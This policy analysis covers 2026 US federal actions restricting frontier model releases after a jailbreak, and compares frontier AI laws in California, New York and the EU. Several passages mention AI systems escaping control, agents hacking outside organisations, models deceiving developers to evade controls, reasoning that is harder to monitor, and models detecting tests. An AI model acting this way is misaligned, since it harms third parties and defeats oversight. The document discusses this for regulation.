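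Despite the approval, the government restricted access to the models after officials learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

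Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce often sends such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. This one applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic.

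The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

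Lutnick warned of that risk but gave no details of the evidence for it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. It did so because his order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to, say, a French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa.

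Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. No developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by the leading companies. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Officials could reasonably have feared that a jailbreak found within three days would soon lead to worse ones, especially since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. But weaker public models could also find the flaws in the Amazon report, so withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

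Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as a list of organisations and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list included major American companies and government agencies, according to *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

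### What Anthropic changed to get its models back

Anthropic added the classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

Anthropic also promised to give designated officials expanded early access to any future model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. Anthropic's engineers would work beside the officials during the tests. The company also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, send it threat reports before publishing them, and provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

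Anthropic had already been doing some of this work with the government for nearly two years, and neither side has published a list of conditions. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick mentioned in his second letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The promises therefore probably helped, and may matter more in the long run than a classifier written for one jailbreak.

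Mythos 5 came back more slowly than Fable 5. Even after Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about which other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, could use the model.

### The staged launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's second letter and gave it only to a small group of partners. TechSpot, citing The Information, reports that Altman told his staff the government had asked for a staggered launch, with the government approving customers case by case. The White House's science and technology office and its National Cyber Director's office had raised concerns. The administration reportedly wanted American intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the model.

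OpenAI told Fortune that it gave officials a list of names and that they gave feedback. It is unclear from this whether the officials could remove names.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed to the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad launch. It objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", saying that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. But OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. That makes it harder to attribute the whole delay to the government.

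CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the public launch. OpenAI scheduled it for the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed the report. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The two accounts could both be true, because officials may have told OpenAI that they had no remaining concerns without claiming any power to stop the launch.

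### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline in the June order. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The Next Web quotes an official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

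The next day, officials went through the final version with selected companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the participants had to rely largely on memory, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. A model under review must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

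Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix anything.

The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. Developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights, so a review before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones. But a US government review would delay American companies' releases without stopping a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model.

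It makes sense to keep the cyber benchmarks classified, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and foreign governments learn less about what American testers look for. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify. In September, people involved told Axios that they still did not know how companies should approach the government or who would review their models. One suggested that the definition of a covered model was vague too, likening it to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

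Companies outside the meetings had even less information. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. The secrecy is a particular problem for smaller developers, which may not know whether their next model needs a review until they have already planned the launch. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework, partly so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

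The secrecy affected allies too. In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The following month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished.

### The White House accord of 29 September

By late September, a series of incidents had increased pressure on the administration to do more. Trump responded by gathering industry leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

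The one-page accord calls for companies to have "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* also lists internal monitoring. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

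Under the June order, officials examine a model before its release. The accord instead asks companies to regulate themselves and let outsiders check their work. It includes Meta, which had no testing agreement with CAISI, but not Microsoft, which had one. The accord has had at least some effect, since OpenAI presents its embedded evaluators as a way of honoring it.

The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called it only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

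### Is this de facto licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company must ask permission before it acts, an official can refuse, and the company faces a penalty if it goes ahead anyway. Lutnick's June letter fit this description for foreign users of two models. Anthropic could not separate those users from Americans, so the letter in effect banned releasing the models to anyone. The GPT-5.6 case is less clear, because OpenAI agreed to a request and no threat against the company has become public.

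To many observers, the two cases together looked like a policy. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and concluded from the request to OpenAI that it was not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order really created an involuntary system of prior approval. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

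Better evidence that the process is not fully voluntary came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls as head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. At a House committee hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that any company thinking of ignoring the route in the June order now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

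Companies may also take part because review benefits them. Just Security suggests that official review lets leading developers borrow the government's authority and makes it harder for newcomers to compete. OpenAI's executives had said in June that they would push for mandatory evaluations. If a company wants the review anyway, its decision to submit a model shows little about whether it felt forced to.

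Comparing the system to licensing also makes it look slightly better than it is. A licence normally protects its holder, but if Freifeld's source is right, the government approved Fable 5 and then forced it off the market three days after launch.

"De facto licensing" describes June and July fairly well for the few American companies with the strongest closed models. The case for the term is weaker after August. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and released it, which could have happened under a licensing system or after a voluntary review that went well. The clearest test would be if a leading developer refused review and released its model anyway.

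### Did Commerce have the legal power?

Export controls were an awkward fit. They normally restrict the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge, but Fable 5 users receive only the model's answers. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both find the order's legal basis novel. It depended on several assumptions that lawyers could challenge.

| What the order assumed | Why it is doubtful |
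|---|---|
| The model itself is a controlled technology | Commerce had apparently never treated a model this way, apart from its weights or source code. The law covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick named none |
| Using a model remotely is an export | In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that using cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands |
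| Serving a foreigner inside the United States is also an export | This requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 Commerce said that potential access alone was not a release |
| The rule on military intelligence can cover all foreigners | The rule concerns users from particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela |

Commerce could defend the order by pointing to distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of using. If someone can reproduce the technology from enough of a model's answers, giving access to the model arguably transfers the technology.

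The Harvard essay responds that the mere possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into a release, and it draws a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code. The comparison is persuasive, though less so if distilling a model becomes much easier than reconstructing source code.

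The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who handle a model's weights, because showing someone the weights probably does count as releasing the technology. Yet Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, while Fable 5's ordinary customers had to wait, even though his authority over them was weakest.

Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let Commerce regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the department lacked that power. Rep. Liccardo's office called the order a significant new use of export controls in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June.

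On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority, and made a free-speech argument that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. That protection is in the law on economic sanctions, which Lutnick did not use, but export rules contain a similar exception for widely distributed software. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, which gives a court a reason to avoid ruling on these questions.

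The lack of process is a separate objection, whether or not Commerce had the power. Anthropic had to comply before seeing written evidence. Kessler told the committee that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. This makes the letters fast but removes a chance for another department to notice a mistake. Critics told Fortune that companies had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

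### The fear of favouritism

Anthropic's quarrel with the administration made the order look suspicious. One contributor to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and thought they were using the law to hurt a company they disliked.

The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, but Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI received only a request and could begin its release with a group of partners. Timing could explain part of the difference, since Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the jailbreak and GPT-5.6 had not yet been released. The government has not published its criteria, so nobody outside it can tell whether timing or politics mattered more.

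Kessler also faced questions about Amazon, which competes with Anthropic in some markets and whose researchers had found the jailbreak. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own assessment of the risks.

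Choosing the trusted partners gives officials another favour to grant. The June order contains no criteria for the choice, although early access to a frontier model could be valuable to a bank or a security company. Just Security notes that the law firm A&O Shearman quickly advised companies to approach agencies and position themselves for selection. The advice is sensible for clients, but a company that lobbies well could get the model before one that needs it more.

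### The security case, and the case for a statute

The government has a serious case for acting quickly. Officials may know about foreign intelligence services' plans that they cannot publish. Passing a law or writing an ordinary regulation takes far longer than an attacker needs to exploit a flaw. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts the order's legal basis, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to fear foreign military intelligence.

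That is an argument for an emergency power, and Anthropic does not reject one. On the day it lost its models, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that no lab should be making such decisions unilaterally. Both companies would benefit from predictable rules and could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor could.

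The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argues that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", a direct objection to letting the NSA decide which models are covered. The NSA probably knows more about cyber attacks than any civilian agency, so a civilian regulator would still need its help.

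Commerce could also make its existing approach more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish a temporary export category with technical parameters, so every developer would know which abilities worry the government. This would help with the complaint about secrecy, but Commerce would still have to persuade a court that using a model remotely is an export.

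Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Just Security warns that a mandatory system could entrench the few companies that helped to design it. A statute would have to address that risk, for instance by requiring published criteria and letting any developer challenge a decision.

If such a law had existed in June, Commerce might still have suspended Fable 5 over a weekend, but it would have had to show Anthropic the evidence. Anthropic could then have shown an independent reviewer that weaker models found the same flaws. Instead, it made that argument in private meetings while its customers waited more than two weeks.

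## What California, New York and the European Union require

Congress has not passed the kind of statute that Anthropic and OpenAI say they want, but both companies already have to follow state and EU laws. California's frontier AI law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026. All three make developers disclose risks and report accidents. In the EU, developers who sign the code of practice also agree not to release a model whose risks are too high, and the Commission can have a model taken off the market.

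| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue | Full duties above $500 million a year | Full duties above $500 million a year | No minimum |
| Due by release | Safety framework, transparency report | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Notification, safety framework, model report |
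| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Duty not to release | Only if the company's own framework contains one | Only if the company's own framework contains one | Yes, for companies that signed the Code |

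### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers any developer that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the full text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A company that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning is therefore covered, because its total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

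Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer above the computing limit must still publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue would break the law by hiding an incident without facing a fine under it.

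The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

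Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own framework, which is the closest the law comes to a duty not to release. If a company's framework promises to hold back any model that reaches a certain threshold until specific safeguards are ready, releasing such a model without them breaks the law. A vague framework is much harder to violate. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's framework already allows it to lower its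 requirements after a less careful rival releases a dangerous model, so doing that would not violate the framework.

A large developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report, which can be a system card, summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Giving a model to any third party to use counts as a release, so the duty covers restricted releases and published weights, but giving a model to outside testers doesn't count. Publishing the report satisfies the duty even if the results are alarming, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the state to read them before releasing the model.

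After release, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

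SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to their superiors, the attorney general or a federal authority, but it doesn't mention reports to journalists.

### New York's RAISE Act and the rule it lost

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". PYMNTS reports that the attorney general could have sought injunctions, as well as fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state could therefore have asked a judge to order a model kept off the market.

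New York has since dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews also mentions pressure from the technology industry in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replace the original article with one based closely on SB 53. The new text, which the New York State Senate publishes, does not include the ban, and its section on violations provides only for fines.

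Hochul's objection has some merit. Courts know the term "unreasonable risk" from cases about cars and medicines, but there is much less agreement about what a reasonable developer would do with a model like GPT-6 Astra. A company could have learned what the rule meant only after releasing a model and being sued. But the legislature could have made the ban more specific instead of removing it.

The amended law is still stricter than California's in a few ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how they approach it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules that require more reporting. But the final version leaves out the third-party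 audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York also requires registration, which looks a little like licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. Developers renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The law requires no safety tests for this statement and doesn't let the office refuse it because a model is dangerous.

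### The European Union's rules and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American limit. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, and a developer can argue that its model shouldn't qualify despite being above it. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers, and it applies to foreign companies that put their models on the European market.

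Developers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts completed the code in July 2025, and companies can choose whether to sign it. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed. The others have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

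Under the Code, a signatory decides in advance what level of systemic risk it considers acceptable, and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must first take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model, keeping it off the market or recalling it.

This is a duty not to release a model, which neither state law imposes. It also applies during development, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff. The company sets the standard and makes the initial judgment, much as it does under its own safety framework. Here, though, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives the framework and a report on each model, and can challenge the company's reasoning.

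The AI Office doesn't approve models before release. If it is worried about one, it can ask for information and demand access to test the model. Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* then lets the Commission request, "where necessary and appropriate", that the developer meet its legal obligations or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also request safeguards if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.

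The EU AI Act attaches no separate condition to a recall. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a recall as the most extreme option when the office finds noncompliance or serious systemic risk. The office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses a recall request.

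Fines are also much higher in Europe. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 20 minutes of revenue, while 3% of a year's revenue is about $800 million.

### What one company would have to file

Larkfield, an invented company with staff in San Francisco and New York, had revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and has signed the European Code. On 1 February 2027 it decides to train its first frontier model, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Training starts on 1 March, and Larkfield releases the model in the United States and Europe on 1 June.

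| When | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 15 February | Nothing | Nothing | Notify the Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the limit |
| 1 March, training starts | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework, file the disclosure statement with the new office and pay its share of costs | Nothing further yet |
| By 22 March | Nothing | Nothing | Complete a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and give it to the AI Office within five business days |
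| Every three months | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of internal-use risks | Send the new office the same kind of summary | No quarterly filing, but update the model report if its safety case weakens |
| By 1 June, release | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report | Give the AI Office a model report, prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, as a foreign company, appoint a representative in the EU |

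Larkfield can use a single system card as its transparency report for both California and New York. In Europe, the Code gives Larkfield up to 15 business days after release to finish the model report if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version on time.

At 9 a.m. on 10 July, Larkfield's staff learn that the model has escaped a customer's control and disrupted a hospital's computers in Paris, injuring a patient. If people are still in imminent danger, California and New York both require Larkfield to warn an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 11 July. Larkfield must also report the incident to New York by 9 a.m. on 13 July and to California by 25 July. It must report to the EU's AI Office by 12 July if the disruption to critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible. If it isn't, but the patient is seriously hurt, the deadline is 25 July.

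If nobody had been hurt and the attack had caused $200 million in damage, the states would probably receive no report. The damage would be below the $1 billion threshold, and loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Larkfield would have to report the attack only if the model had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The European rules could still require a report for serious harm to property.

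The laws differ most if Larkfield's own tests show in May that the model is unacceptably dangerous. California and New York let the company publish that result and release the model the same day, unless its own framework forbids the release. The Code requires the company to reduce the risk first. If Larkfield had used only 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, only the European rules would have applied.

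### How the laws have worked so far

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of SB 53, California's AI safety law. State officials said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The breach caused no known deaths or injuries. OpenAI might still have had to report it if its models had used deception against the company and materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts such deception only in tests designed to elicit it, so the models' being in a cybersecurity test wouldn't necessarily have excused OpenAI.

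The gap was partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Reporting a near miss is a small burden for a company, and a state that receives reports only after harm has occurred can't use them to prevent that harm. Another late amendment cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

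*Trust but Verify*, a report published in November by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, is more positive about SB 53, which it describes as a way to gather evidence. Governments that regulate too early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people unprotected, so California lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the results and has officials check their claims. The report finds that much still depends on how the state carries out the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports.

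It also finds that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own development. The first two gaps are serious weaknesses in a system meant to verify what companies say. Under SB 53, officials can receive and review reports but have no right to test a model or inspect a company. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

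The EU has been more active. From August 2025 the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it still prefers to start with these. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

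Some politicians thought the office had been too passive. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised this power publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

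In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

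Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI's breach happened during a test. The Commission can argue that the Code requires developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is meant to help companies follow the Act and can't extend it. If the Act doesn't cover models at this stage, the EU could recall a released model but would have much less power over an unreleased one, even if it were more dangerous.

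### The case for transparency alone

The best argument for requiring only disclosure is that nobody knows enough to write good safety standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law written in 2023 might have required tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, but not tests of whether agents can break out of their containers. Under SB 53, a developer can replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature to change the law.

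Disclosure also gives people outside the company evidence they can use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that it can create the information that future policy will need. OpenAI's critics relied heavily on figures from OpenAI's own system card when they objected to the launch of GPT-6 Astra. A company that has to publish embarrassing results may fix the problem before releasing the model, even though the law would allow the release.

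Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 aligns only partly or vaguely with ten principles of AI governance, and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

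Disclosure can also work as intended without preventing a risky release. For instance, publishing the finding that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor didn't oblige OpenAI to hold the model back. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how much harm the first serious mistake could do. People can learn from a faulty product and regulate the next one, but that is a poor approach to a model that could help somebody cause an epidemic.

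### Amodei's case for a power to block

Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California and New York and a similar law in Illinois, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they were no longer enough. He says that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so stricter laws might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws proved that the risks were real.

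Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every AI model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

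The proposal would fix the main weakness of SB 53, because a bad result could stop a release even if the developer disagreed. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. Aviation regulators can use decades of accident and engineering data to judge which tests predict a crash. Tests of a model's alignment are much less reliable, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A regulator would have to rely on similar evidence to the developer's, but would have less reason to interpret it generously.

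In December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would require developers to address severe risks before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators to large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a companion bill, SB 27, would let the same office limit the computing power developers use for frontier research. Both bills are only proposals. The office currently has no right to test models, so it would need many more technical staff or very good evaluators if AB 1 gave it the power to suspend them.

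### Industry objections and federal override

Opponents of the state laws think even the current requirements go too far. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and be expensive to prepare. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both reduce the risk of exposure by allowing developers to redact such information. The leading developers also published safety frameworks and system cards before either law required them, so much of the work isn't new. OpenAI has combined its obligations under Californian and European law in one governance framework.

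A stronger objection is that one state's law affects the whole country. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the "de facto national standard" because so many AI companies are based there. Developers are unlikely to make a separate model for California, so voters in the other 49 states would live with rules they had no say in.

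Courts read the Constitution's commerce clause as preventing states from placing excessive burdens on trade between them, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues on this basis that many state AI bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders that outweigh the local benefits. This argument would be hard to make against SB 53, which mostly requires documents, but easier against a law like AB 1, under which one state could suspend the training of a model meant for the whole world.

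The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which may help it survive a legal challenge. In practice, this limit excludes almost nothing, because every leading model has users in the state.

The Trump administration has also tried to restrain the states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the bill shortly after the president issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. The order could not overturn those laws, because that would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

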